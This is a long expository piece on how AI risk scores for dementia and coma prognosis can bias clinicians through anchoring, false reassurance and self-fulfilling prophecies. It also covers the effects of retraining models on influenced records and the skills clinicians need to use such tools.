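Clinicians can also give too little weight to background risk. In *How medical professional students view older people with dementia*, health students diagnosed a patient described as either 42 or 72 years old. Dementia made up 33.7% of diagnoses for the younger patient and 37.3% for the older one, which was not a statistically significant difference. Dementia is far more common at 72, so the same symptoms should have led to quite different diagnoses. The participants were students and did not use AI, but someone who disregards a patient's age may also disregard an AI risk score.

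### Anchoring and confirmation bias

If Joan's memory recovers after she stops taking a sleeping tablet, the neurologist should sharply lower the 46%. A neurologist who anchors on the score might lower it only to 40%. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* gives an example of anchoring from emergency departments, where doctors may send a patient home from the area for minor cases when they would have admitted the same patient from the area for serious ones.

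Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured hypothesis and to explain away evidence against it. A neurologist with this bias who suspects Alzheimer's disease asks Joan whether she gets lost or repeats herself, but not whether she sleeps badly. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, explain that anchoring affects how much weight people give to initial information, whereas confirmation bias affects how they seek and judge later evidence. Even an irrelevant number can be an anchor, but confirmation bias requires a hypothesis, such as a named disease. A prediction of "30% risk of Alzheimer's disease" contains both a number and a disease, so it could cause either bias.

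Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias matters because the remedies differ. According to Martínez and Martínez, a pause before the final decision or an alternative starting figure may reduce anchoring, while confirmation bias often requires a deliberate search for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. They also point out that an anchor can help, since a doctor who starts from an accurate base rate is less likely to ignore how rare a disease is. A well-calibrated risk score could serve the same purpose.

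Experiments often fail to separate the two biases. Martínez and Martínez discuss one in which a diagnosis suggested by the patient swayed physicians. The researchers had not recorded the physicians' earlier suspicions, so the suggestion may have shifted their first impression, distorted their later reasoning, or both. A clearer experiment would compare a suggested disease with an irrelevant cue, such as the patient's place in the queue, and have some physicians state their hypotheses before seeing the cue and others afterwards. The tests they then ordered would show whether they were looking only for supporting evidence.

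The most relevant experiment on confirmation bias used a case of neurological disease but tested psychiatrists rather than neurologists. Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias* (2011), gave 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students a written case that looked like depression but was actually Alzheimer's disease. After choosing a preliminary diagnosis, participants could ask for more detail on up to 12 items, half pointing to depression and half to Alzheimer's. Of the psychiatrists, 13% mainly sought support for their first diagnosis, compared with 25% of the students.

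*Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* reports that 30% of the psychiatrists who mainly sought supporting evidence made a final diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, compared with 53% of those whose search was balanced and 73% of those who mainly sought contrary evidence. All the psychiatrists who reached the wrong diagnosis also proposed unsuitable treatment, such as antidepressants.

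These figures are weaker than they look, because 13% of 75 is only about ten people. The psychiatrists also chose their own strategies, so those who already doubted that the patient had depression may have been more likely to seek contrary evidence and more willing to change their minds. Confirmatory searching accounts for only a minority of the errors, since the percentages imply that about 31 psychiatrists reached the wrong diagnosis and only about seven of them had mainly sought support for their first one. The experiment also did not involve AI, and a dementia risk score would push clinicians in the opposite direction, towards Alzheimer's disease and away from depression.

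### Premature closure and false reassurance

Premature closure means ending the search for a diagnosis too soon. A neurologist with confirmation bias keeps asking Joan questions, but only about Alzheimer's disease. One who stops too soon sees the score, hears the complaint and refers her without asking what medicines she takes.

Martínez and Martínez cite experiments in which physicians were more likely to settle early on a diagnosis when the case contained a striking feature typical of that disease. A high risk score at the top of a patient's record might have a similar effect, but the experiments did not test this. In the closest experiment with AI, the one on respiratory failure, clinicians overlooked conditions when the tool withheld its predictions for them. They may have stopped looking once the remaining predictions offered an explanation.

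In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, premature closure was one of the three biases that physicians most often identified in their own errors, along with anchoring and availability bias (the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of diseases that come easily to mind). This survey is weak evidence about what caused the errors, because the physicians already knew that they had been wrong. Martínez and Martínez cite a study in which even specialists in diagnostic error often disagreed about which biases had occurred in a given case.

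For Maria, the corresponding danger is false reassurance. A neurologist might take her 3% score for Alzheimer's disease to mean that nothing is wrong and send her home without addressing her 39% chance of depression. The low score also doesn't rule out dementia, and its probability can rise if new symptoms appear.

The clearest experimental evidence that AI can falsely reassure clinicians comes from breast screening, where readers missed more cancers when the AI had left them unmarked. The evidence in neurology is weaker: PredictND's users, and one of two Munich trainees who read brain-volume reports, also missed more patients when they had the software's output. False reassurance would explain both results, but so would a stricter threshold for diagnosing disease.

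The aneurysm experiment comes closest to testing anchoring with AI in neurology. False flags from the AI made trainees less sure that normal vessels were normal, but the experiment tested how radiologists interpret images. None of the experiments described here tested whether an AI prediction changes how a neurologist interprets a patient's complaint, and those cited above on confirmation bias and premature closure did not involve AI.

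### How a prediction becomes a diagnosis

The tool in the thought experiment estimated whether Joan has Alzheimer's disease now. Many tools instead forecast whether a patient will develop dementia within a set number of years, which is weaker evidence of what is causing today's symptoms. Joan could be forgetting names at 66 because she sleeps badly, and still develop dementia at 74.

A forecast can turn into a diagnosis through a series of small changes in wording. Suppose a tool estimates that Joan has a 30% risk of dementia within ten years. The software displays this as "high risk", and her doctor writes "high risk of Alzheimer's" in the record. A colleague shortens this to "?early Alzheimer's", and a hospital letter later omits the question mark. The record no longer shows the probability or the time period, and it names Alzheimer's even though the tool forecast dementia of any kind.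 If Joan later arrives at an emergency department suddenly confused, a doctor who reads the letter may blame dementia and miss an infection.

Patients may also confuse a risk with a diagnosis when they receive screening results, as Gerards, Baumeister and colleagues (2025) warn in *Dementia risk estimation in persons at risk and the predictive turn*. But Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2021), in *Ethical Implications of Alzheimer's Disease Prediction in Asymptomatic Individuals through Artificial Intelligence*, cite interviews in which people with an "elevated" biomarker understood that their risk was higher but uncertain. They wanted to know how a measurement on a continuous scale had become one of two categories.

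### Brain age in people with normal tests

Brain age is a difficult case because it can raise concern about a person whose test results are all normal. Software estimates a person's age from an MRI scan, and researchers subtract the person's actual age. If Joan is 66 and her brain looks like that of a typical 71-year-old, the difference is +5 years.

*Comparison of Brain Age With Standard MRI Assessment for Dementia Risk Stratification* (De Vries, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) calculated this difference for 799 patients at an Amsterdam memory clinic, 412 with SCD and 387 with MCI. Half of the patients were followed for more than 3.2 years. Dementia developed in 39 of those with SCD and 196 of those with MCI.

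Among patients with subjective cognitive decline (SCD), each extra year of brain age was associated with a 9% higher relative risk of dementia (95% confidence interval 3% to 15%), after adjusting for age, sex, a short cognitive test and the usual visual ratings of the scan. In mild cognitive impairment (MCI), the increase was only 1% and could have been due to chance. The researchers got these results with BrainageR, a free program. When they repeated the analysis with cNeuro, a commercial program, the increase was 17% in SCD and 4% in MCI, both statistically significant. At least one author is affiliated with Combinostics, which sells cNeuro.

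A relative risk means little without a starting risk. If each extra year of brain age raises the risk of dementia by 9%, Joan's five extra years would raise hers by about 54% (confidence interval 16% to 101%). If a similar woman whose brain looks its age has a 10% chance of dementia within ten years, Joan's chance is about 15%, so she would still have about an 85% chance of avoiding it.

De Vries and colleagues also found that a cutoff of −2.6 years best separated SCD patients who developed dementia from those who did not. A patient whose brain looks exactly their age therefore falls into the "high" group.

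| Patients with SCD | Dementia within 2 years | Dementia within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Brain at least 2.6 years younger than the patient | 1% | 9% |
| All others ("high" brain age) | 5% | 31% |

Clinicians can therefore infer little about the next two years from a "high" result, and more than two-thirds of the group were still expected to be free of dementia after ten. The researchers see more promise in low results, which they suggest could reassure patients if other studies confirm the cutoff. But dementia within two years was rare in both groups. Predicting "no dementia" for every patient with SCD would have been right at least 95% of the time, so the 99% for a young-looking brain is a small improvement.

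The ten-year figure is less reassuring than the short-term one, and the two are easy to confuse. *До появления признаков*, a news report by the Russian television channel Пятый канал, gave people with young-looking brains a 99% chance of avoiding dementia over the next decade, but the study's ten-year figure is 91%. The gap between the short and long term is much larger in MCI, where an estimated 11% of patients below that group's own cutoff had dementia within two years and 72% within ten. The ten-year estimates rest on relatively few patients, because most had much shorter follow-up. Even so, a doctor who used a low brain age to reassure the bookkeeper could badly mislead her.

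Several problems make the cutoff hard to apply to one person. De Vries and colleagues chose it using the same patients on whom they measured its performance, which usually makes results look better than they will elsewhere. In earlier tests, the programs' age estimates were wrong by about four years on average, more than the 2.6 years on which the classification depends. The eight scanners in the study also shifted the estimates by different amounts, so a patient scanned on another machine could fall into a different group.

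Brain age also overlaps with what doctors can already learn. In SCD, adding brain age to the clinical information and visual ratings raised the C-index, a ranking measure similar to the area under the ROC curve, from 0.77 to 0.79. When the model already included amyloid status, adding brain age left the C-index unchanged at 0.84.

For Joan, a brain age of 71 is therefore a modest reason to repeat her memory tests earlier than planned, especially if she has not had an amyloid test. It does not explain why she forgets names. It also does not point specifically to Alzheimer's disease, because 17 of the 39 SCD patients who developed dementia had another type, including seven with dementia with Lewy bodies, which can cause hallucinations. A neurologist who thinks only of Alzheimer's disease might not ask about hallucinations.

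A young-looking brain makes dementia somewhat less likely for Maria but does not explain her complaint. Balakumar and Pan (2026), in *Brain-predicted age difference may reliably predict dementia progression*, a news summary for physicians, suggest that brain age can help reassure the "worried well", but the scan cannot establish that she is well. The Amsterdam clinic diagnosed SCD only after ruling out psychiatric disorders, so its results do not apply to a patient whose doctor has not yet asked about depression. The study was also retrospective and did not test whether doctors who see a brain age make better judgements or ask fewer questions.

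### Is a positive biomarker a disease?

A biomarker such as amyloid is more specific than brain age, but experts disagree about whether to diagnose Alzheimer's disease in people who test positive and have no cognitive impairment. According to Gerards and colleagues, the 2024 criteria of the International Working Group, a panel of dementia researchers, require both positive biomarkers and symptoms characteristic of the disease. The group classifies people with positive biomarkers and normal cognition as only "at risk". Under the criteria that a workgroup of the Alzheimer's Association, a US charity, set out the same year, certain abnormal biomarkers are enough to diagnose the disease, and symptoms determine its stage.

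The biological definition treats disease as a process in the body that can exist before anyone feels ill. Doctors already say that a person has cancer when screening finds a tumour that causes no symptoms. By this definition, if amyloid and tau tests reliably detect the process behind Alzheimer's disease, a person with positive results has the disease. Supporters add that treatment may work best before brain tissue is lost, so researchers need a way to identify patients early.

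The International Working Group gives more weight to what happens to the person. Many people with amyloid in their brains never develop dementia, so a positive test alone does not show that someone will. On this view, diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from such a test would expose many people to fear and stigma over an illness whose symptoms they will never experience. *Before it is too late* (Schicktanz, Schweda and colleagues, 2014) describes a related criticism, that predicting dementia before symptoms appear will mainly lead to overdiagnosis.

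The Amsterdam data offer some support to both sides. Among the 334 patients with SCD who had amyloid results, dementia developed in 27 of the 89 who tested positive (30%) and in 7 of the 245 who tested negative (3%). Amyloid was a strong predictor, yet 70% of those who had it did not develop dementia during follow-up. Supporters of the biological definition can reply that the disease develops over decades, while median follow-up in the SCD group was 4.4 years. Longer studies could show how many people eventually decline, but not whether a process that never causes symptoms should be called a disease.

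Even under the biological definition, a positive test does not show that amyloid is causing a patient's current symptoms. If Joan tests positive, she could have Alzheimer's disease by that definition and still be forgetting names because of depression. The two groups differ less in their advice than in their definitions, since the Alzheimer's Association workgroup does not recommend routine testing of people without symptoms.

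### Whether to make the prediction at all

Ursin and colleagues examined 18 publications for arguments about using AI to predict Alzheimer's disease in people without symptoms. The main arguments in favour are that people have a right to know their risk and that knowing it lets them arrange their finances, housing and care while they can still make decisions. They may also adopt healthier habits or join a drug trial.

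One argument against predicting a neurological disease is the lack of a treatment that alters it. Without one, a correct prediction may mainly bring anxiety, stigma, and trouble with insurers, employers or driving-licence authorities. Errors can also harm patients, since a false positive can lead to invasive tests and a false negative can cause them to miss care. Doctors may also be unable to explain why the software made its prediction, which makes it harder for patients to give informed consent.

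Ursin and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing a test that a person requests from one that a doctor proposes. They argue that respecting autonomy means giving people information they want and not imposing information they don't want. They conclude that doctors should offer prediction only on request and, for now, only within research. But they also say that doctors should not hide that such tests exist. In practice, telling a worried patient that a test exists is close to offering it.

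Part of the argument is out of date, because doctors can now prescribe drugs that remove amyloid to some patients with MCI or mild dementia. The objection still applies to people without symptoms. Gerards and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that no disease-modifying drug was approved for them, although trials were under way. Ursin and colleagues also assume that AI can only report whether a person has a condition, but BrainSee and brain age each give a number. A number gives the patient more information than a yes or no, but still does not explain why the software produced it.

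The literature that Ursin and colleagues reviewed supports testing people who seek help for symptoms more than testing people who have none. Joan and Maria do not fit neatly into either group, because both have sought help for a symptom but no test confirms an impairment. Under expert criteria cited by Gerards and colleagues, spinal fluid tests are inappropriate for people with subjective cognitive decline unless they are at increased risk. If doctors counted a high brain age as increased risk, they could use a weak prediction to decide who gets a more informative but invasive test.

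Gerards and colleagues are studying what people in Germany, Switzerland and Spain expect from such predictions, in a project called PreTAD. The "predictive turn" in its full title refers to medicine's shift from diagnosing illness to estimating the risk of it. They start from two problems with prediction, which are that it reveals only a risk and that it may come without a treatment. They also note arguments for prediction, including an estimate that tackling modifiable risk factors could prevent up to 45% of dementia cases, though this is not evidence that people change their habits after receiving a risk score.

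The project plans to include 2,760 cognitively healthy adults, 150 close relatives of people with dementia and 240 people with subjective cognitive decline. Except for those in a one-off online survey, participants are randomly assigned to imagine a blood test result showing either a high risk of Alzheimer's dementia or a risk similar to the general population's. They answer questions about how the result would likely affect their lives, and answer them again six months later. The answers may help doctors learn what people want to know, but people often predict their own reactions badly. The project uses its questionnaire on memory complaints only to screen participants, so it is not designed to show whether a risk result changes the complaints people report.

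### What patients notice once they know their risk

Lineweaver and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Effect of Knowledge of APOE Genotype on Subjective and Objective Memory Performance in Healthy Older Adults* (2014). They assessed 144 people, some of whom knew whether they carried a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Among carriers, those who knew rated their memory as worse than those who did not, and also did worse on a test of verbal recall. Among non-carriers, those who knew rated their memory as better but did no better on the test. An AI prediction might have a larger or smaller effect.

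Studies of distress do not show whether a prediction changes how people read their symptoms, because someone can take the news calmly and still begin to notice forgotten names. Schicktanz and colleagues warn that predictive information can harm people's self-image, but note that REVEAL, a study of genetic risk disclosure, suggested milder effects than feared. Gerards and colleagues likewise report no major psychological harm in the limited data on cognitively normal research participants who learned their biomarker results.

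If Joan first complained after learning her score, her complaint is weaker evidence of Alzheimer's disease. In the thought experiment, 80% of women with the disease and 40% of women without it complained of forgetting names. Suppose that knowing about a high score raises the rate among women without the disease to 60% but doesn't change the rate among women with it. Joan's complaint would then raise her probability of disease from 30% to 36%, instead of to 46%. To judge which estimate better fits her case, a neurologist would need to ask when she first noticed the problem and when she learned her score.

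Joan may also tell a doctor who has never seen the score that she thinks she has Alzheimer's disease. In the experiment that Martínez and Martínez discuss, a diagnosis suggested by the patient was enough to sway physicians. The prediction could therefore influence this doctor too, and the doctor might mistake Joan's suggestion for independent evidence.

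## Predictions that influence the outcomes used to check them

Researchers check a prediction against what later happens to the patient, or against the diagnosis a clinician later records. Either check can be unreliable if clinicians acted on the prediction first, because they may have caused the predicted outcome or recorded the tool's answer as their own diagnosis.

### A forecast that cannot be wrong

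Nine in ten cardiac arrests are immediately fatal. Resuscitated patients often stay in a coma because their brains went without oxygen, and doctors have to judge within days whether these patients are likely to recover. If the outlook is poor, the doctors and the family may agree to withdraw life-sustaining treatment.

Suppose a model assesses 200 of these patients and marks 100 as certain to do badly. With continued care, 10 of the marked patients and 80 of the others would recover. The doctors trust the model and withdraw treatment from everyone it marked.

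| | Treatment continued for all | Treatment withdrawn from marked patients |
|---|---|---|
| Marked patients who recover | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Unmarked patients who recover | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| False-alarm rate (share of recovering patients whom the model marked) | 10 of 90 (11%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 100% |

None of the 100 patients the model picked survived, so none could be counted as a false alarm, and the measured false-alarm rate is zero. The rate would also be zero if the model had picked the patients at random.

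In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) call such a forecast "transformative" if it changed the outcome, as it did for the 10 patients, and "operative" if the patient would have done badly anyway, as the other 90 would have. Nobody can tell the two groups apart afterwards, so none of the 100 deaths is evidence that the model works. Withdrawing treatment may still have been a reasonable decision for each patient.

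If doctors continue treatment because of an overly optimistic prediction and the patient survives with devastating brain damage, the family and staff see the error. Mertens and colleagues warn that clinicians who regularly see only this kind of error may become steadily more pessimistic.

### How often treatment may end too soon

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to review the cases of 1,431 patients from one centre in Pittsburgh whose deaths left it unclear whether they could have recovered. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of them because of a poor neurological outlook. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, in some cases perhaps after doctors had decided against more aggressive care.

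In 64% of cases, at least one expert thought the patient would have had a 1% or better chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. That threshold is low, and all the experts who reviewed a case agreed that the patient met it in only 16% of cases. In 14% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 10% or more. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates.

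The timing is more worrying, because a quarter of the withdrawals of treatment for neurological reasons came within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest, while a quarter of the patients who recovered took 91 hours or more to wake. In the retrospective study *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors limited treatment early in about a third of patients whose prognosis was still indeterminate.

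### What the guidelines require

Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025*, list self-fulfilling prophecy among the major biases in this field. They cite a 2013 review in which 64 of 73 studies were at risk of it. Under their guideline, doctors should wait at least 72 hours after the heartbeat returns and make sure that lingering sedation does not explain the coma. They should consider a poor outcome likely only if at least two of these signs are present:

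- no pupil and corneal reflexes
- a highly abnormal EEG
- no response in the brain's cortex to electrical stimulation of a nerve in each arm
- a high blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a marker of nerve cell damage
- prolonged, generalised muscle jerks
- widespread damage on a brain scan

Doctors should also discuss the prognosis separately from the decision to withdraw treatment, which depends on the patient's wishes and other illnesses too. *The neurological phoenix* explains that the guideline calls for longer observation if the signs are inconclusive. A German guideline from 2023 is stricter and requires three signs before doctors call the prognosis futile, according to *A Critical Review on Misleading Evidence in Cardiac Arrest Trials*.

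The best test of these rules comes from places where doctors continue treatment. In South Korea, the 2021 version of the two-sign rule produced no false alarms among patients whose doctors did not withdraw care, but the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate extended to 3.4%. In a survey of 640 healthcare providers, about half would accept a rate of at most 0.1%. Showing a rate that low would require about 3,000 recovering patients with no false alarms.

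*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 German patients who were still comatose after three days and whose treatment continued for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. In the first week, doctors had tested the eye reflexes of 29 of these patients and found them absent in 5, and one patient who recovered had shown two unfavourable signs. By day 14, no patient with two or more signs went on to recover. The two-sign rule identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly, so it left most patients without a clear forecast.

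With only 33 recoveries, these results are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 11%. Goetze and colleagues also excluded 39 patients whose doctors withdrew treatment early. They argue that few, if any, of these patients would have recovered, because their test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly despite continued care. This argument is reassuring but partly circular, since bad test results may have been one reason doctors withdrew treatment.

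### Accurate and harmful

A model can also keep its accuracy while making patients worse off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with radiotherapy for people with advanced cancer. To spare patients needless side effects, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to those predicted to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients who would benefit more.

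The table adds invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Slow-growing tumour: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumour: alive at six months | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's score improves because the groups now differ more. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful policies sometimes raised this score by more than 0.1, without extreme assumptions about the treatment.

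An accurate prediction can also appear wrong because doctors acted on it. Suppose a model identifies people at high risk of stroke, and their doctors give them a drug that works. Fewer of these patients have strokes, so their stroke rate moves closer to that of the low-risk group and the model's measured accuracy falls. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might switch off a tool that was preventing strokes.

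Good calibration is not a safeguard either. If patients with a predicted stroke risk of 30% receive treatment that lowers their risk to 20%, the model is no longer calibrated for them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors use it for treatment decisions only if it changed no treatment, or changed treatment only where that made no difference to the outcome. They prove this for a simple case, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups, and leave more complicated policies to later work.

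### When the person who sees the score writes the diagnosis

In dementia, the outcome used to check a prediction is often a diagnosis, which the prediction can influence without affecting the patient's health. For example, if a tool wrongly labelled 100 patients with Lewy body dementia as having Alzheimer's disease, neurologists working without the tool might record Alzheimer's disease in 30 of them, while neurologists who saw the label might record it in 50.

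The tool is wrong in all 100 cases. It appears to be right in 30% of them when checked against the diagnoses of neurologists who did not see its label, and in 50% when checked against the diagnoses of those who did. A validation study that used the second group's diagnoses would count the extra 20 points as accuracy, although they come from the tool's influence on the neurologists.

PredictND avoided this problem because the follow-up clinicians did not know the forecasts, but in the Indianapolis trial the doctors who received the alerts also entered the diagnoses.

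### Retraining on influenced records

Developers may later retrain the tool on the clinic's records. A model trained on the older records would estimate that patients like these 100 have Alzheimer's disease 30% of the time, while one trained on the new records would estimate 50%. The new model can't distinguish the 20 diagnoses that the first tool caused from the rest. If its higher score leads neurologists to record Alzheimer's disease even more often, the next version's estimate will be higher still. Neurologists who resist recording the diagnosis can slow or reverse this rise.

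*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), a study of experts who label clinical text with a model's help, warns that retraining a model on labels it has influenced could make it more confident in its mistakes. Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), a study of machine learning outside medicine, classifiers repeatedly retrained on a mix of human labels and their own became more accurate but more biased. A dementia tool might improve on common cases in this way while getting worse at recognising Lewy body dementia.

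When clinicians respond to a prediction with effective treatment, retraining can make the model underestimate risk. Suppose a model marks a group of patients as high-risk and doctors prevent most of the expected deaths. A new model trained on those records will mark similar patients as low-risk. If doctors then stop treating them, more of them will die, and the next model will mark them as high-risk again. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) show mathematically that repeated updating can make scores alternate in this way, or settle at values that match patients' outcomes after doctors have acted on those scores.

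In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated such loops with data from 130,000 critical care admissions. According to I.M. Matters (2023), a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% when the hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury. When the two ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital can therefore damage a model's training data before it has used that model. The clinicians' responses were simulated, so the size of these losses in a real hospital is unknown.

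Clinicians' trust in a model can also make its deterioration harder to detect. In one simulation in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), monitoring software took much longer to detect that a model had deteriorated when clinicians followed its predictions closely. In another, where patients' risk changed in a different way, trust made little difference to detection time.

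### Remedies and their costs

A clinic can have someone who has not seen the score make the final diagnosis. This requires a second clinician's time and records that don't reveal the score, as a note saying "high AI risk" would. It protects the diagnosis from the score's influence but does not solve the problem with the coma patients, because an assessor who knows nothing about the model will still record that they died.

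For those patients, researchers would have to hide the prediction from the doctors who decide on treatment. They can hide a new AI score or a blood marker, but Nolan and colleagues consider it almost impossible to hide the results of a bedside examination and unethical to hide EEGs and brain scans, which may reveal treatable seizures or swelling.

Even a score hidden from doctors can repeat the errors of older tests. If doctors withdraw treatment because of an established test, the patient's death will also appear to confirm a new model that made the same wrong forecast. Mertens and colleagues recommend adjusting for the older test's estimated error rate and, ideally, not training new models on patients whose care current tests have influenced. That may leave too little data for training. Researchers can collect more in countries where doctors rarely withdraw treatment, but intensive care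 there may differ in other ways, and doctors who expect a patient to die may still treat less aggressively.

Autopsy provides evidence that does not depend on what a clinician believed. After a coma, it can show how badly the brain was damaged, though not with certainty whether the patient would have woken. In dementia, an autopsy may come years after the prediction, and only a minority of patients have one. Biomarkers are available sooner, but PET scans are expensive, spinal fluid tests are invasive, and amyloid may be present without causing the symptoms. If only flagged patients are tested, missed cases stay hidden, as in the Mount Sinai delirium study.

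Randomised withholding tests the more practical question of whether patients do better when clinicians see the prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers have access to the model and comparing outcomes between the two groups of patients. Such trials need many clinicians and patients, and some patients will go without a prediction that might have helped them. If the outcome is a diagnosis, the trial also needs assessors who don't know which group a patient was in.

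After the trial, a hospital could keep withholding a small random share of predictions, which would give it records unaffected by the model for monitoring and retraining. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) explains why the share has to be random. Clinicians already ignore some alerts, but their reasons may depend on facts about the patient that are missing from the record, so these patients may not be a fair sample. For coma, withholding the model's score solves only part of the problem, because doctors will still withdraw treatment on other grounds.

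### Do ordinary tests have the same problem?

Predictions made without AI can also influence the outcomes used to check them. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false-alarm rate of 7.7% for the nerve stimulation test, which doctors have long used to predict outcome after cardiac arrest. *Serial measurement of neuron specific enolase improves prognostication in cardiac arrest patients* reports that the treating doctors knew the results of the blood test under study, and acknowledges that all studies of this kind are open to self-fulfilling prophecy. Clinicians' experience has the same flaw, because a neurologist who has seen a hundred patients die after a bad EEG may have learned partly from deaths that followed decisions to stop treatment.

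The objection is a good reason not to hold AI to a standard that older tests have never met, but retraining adds a problem that a blood test does not have. A retrained model can give the same patient a different score because of how doctors responded to the previous version. Doctors' responses to past enolase results do not change the level a laboratory measures in a given sample, although researchers may set the cutoff using contaminated data.

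An AI score could also weaken the two-sign rule if a doctor counts an abnormal EEG and a model's score based on that EEG as two separate signs.

AI predictions are easier to check than a doctor's own examination findings in one respect, because a hospital can run a model and store its predictions for months before any doctor sees them. A doctor who tests a patient's pupils learns the result immediately.

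## The competencies clinicians need

Once a hospital uses a model, a neurologist must decide what each prediction means for one patient. This work requires seven skills that clinicians can learn: finding out what data the developers used and which patients the model works for, recording their own view before seeing the output, recognising a case the model cannot handle, turning a score into a probability, resolving and documenting disagreement, explaining the risk to the patient, and reporting failures.

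### Seven tasks in one consultation

Suppose the bookkeeper's memory clinic uses a tool that combines an MRI scan with memory test scores and flags probable Alzheimer's disease. Before using it on anyone, the neurologist reads that its developers trained it on people with established Alzheimer's disease and on healthy volunteers, nearly all of them white. The bookkeeper has only mild impairment, so the tool may work less well for patients like her than its published figures suggest.

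The neurologist also has to find out what the developers trained the tool to predict. Sánchez describes an audit of a US program, used outside neurology, that selected patients for extra care. Its developers had used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

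A dementia tool trained on recorded diagnoses could have a similar flaw. In *Cultural variation in trust and acceptability of artificial intelligence diagnostics for dementia*, Chandra, Senthilvel and colleagues (2025) point out that doctors often fail to diagnose dementia in people from ethnic minorities and poorer areas. A model trained on those doctors' records could underestimate these patients' risk. UCLA Health's *AI's double-edged impact on neurological care* describes a report in the journal *Neurology* that also warns that AI could widen disparities in neurological care unless hospitals and developers adopt safeguards.

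At the appointment, the neurologist takes the history, examines the bookkeeper and looks at her scan. Before opening the tool's output, the neurologist records a provisional 40% probability of Alzheimer's disease, with low mood and a sleeping tablet the bookkeeper started in the spring as the main alternatives. Experiments have not settled whether committing to an answer first makes clinicians more accurate, but it lets the neurologist compare this earlier opinion with the final one.

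Next, the neurologist checks whether the tool can handle this patient. It has no category for dementia with Lewy bodies, so the neurologist asks the patient's husband about hallucinations. He has noticed none, but he mentions that she took the memory test without her hearing aids. She may have got some answers wrong because she didn't hear the words, and the software would count those errors as memory failures. A nurse repeats the test with the hearing aids in, and the new score is higher but still low for her age and schooling.

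The neurologist then runs the tool, and it flags the patient. The neurologist has already seen the scan and test scores, so if half of the flag's evidence is new, it raises the estimate only to about 57%. That "half" is a guess, so the neurologist treats the result as "a little more likely than not".

The sleeping tablet could still explain much of the problem. Further evidence will help more than a compromise between the neurologist's opinion and the tool's prediction, so the neurologist arranges for the patient to come off the tablet gradually, offers a spinal fluid test and books another memory test in three months. The neurologist also records the provisional view, the flag, the revised estimate and the reason for the change. In an opinion article that Sánchez cites, Daniel Sokol recommends that clinicians be able to justify accepting or rejecting AI advice with a reason other than the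 fact that the system produced it. The neurologist would meet that standard by writing that the software measured more shrinkage of the hippocampus than they had noticed, rather than only that the tool flagged the patient.

A clinic that wants to check the tool's accuracy against the later diagnosis can keep the flag in a separate part of the record.

The neurologist tells the bookkeeper and her husband that Alzheimer's disease is possible, that the tablet may be making her memory worse, and that the next tests should help distinguish between the two. Three months later, her memory scores are normal and her spinal fluid shows no sign of amyloid. The neurologist reports the flag as a probable false alarm to the hospital team responsible for the tool.

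One such report proves little, but many together can reveal patterns that no single clinician could see. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone independently evaluated it. According to Sánchez, researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time and could not judge the model's overall performance. A memory clinic would likewise need to collect both missed cases and false alarms. Sánchez suggests that hospitals also track how often clinicians override a tool, though nobody has yet shown that the override rate can identify a failing tool.

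### What patients want to be told

In November 2023, Chandra and colleagues discussed diagnostic software with 15 members of the public in East London, including representatives of Black and South Asian community groups and people with experience of dementia. All of them trusted clinicians more than software. They wanted to hear that a clinician had made the diagnosis, taking into account information from a computer program. They also suggested that clinicians present AI as one tool among many and tell patients how accurate it is and about any known biases, such as differences between ethnic groups.

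A neurologist can honestly give that account only after forming their own judgement. If they had just adopted the flag, telling the bookkeeper that a clinician made the diagnosis would mislead her about what these participants cared about. The participants also worried that staff might lack training, and that newer professionals in particular might rely on AI reports instead of clinical judgement.

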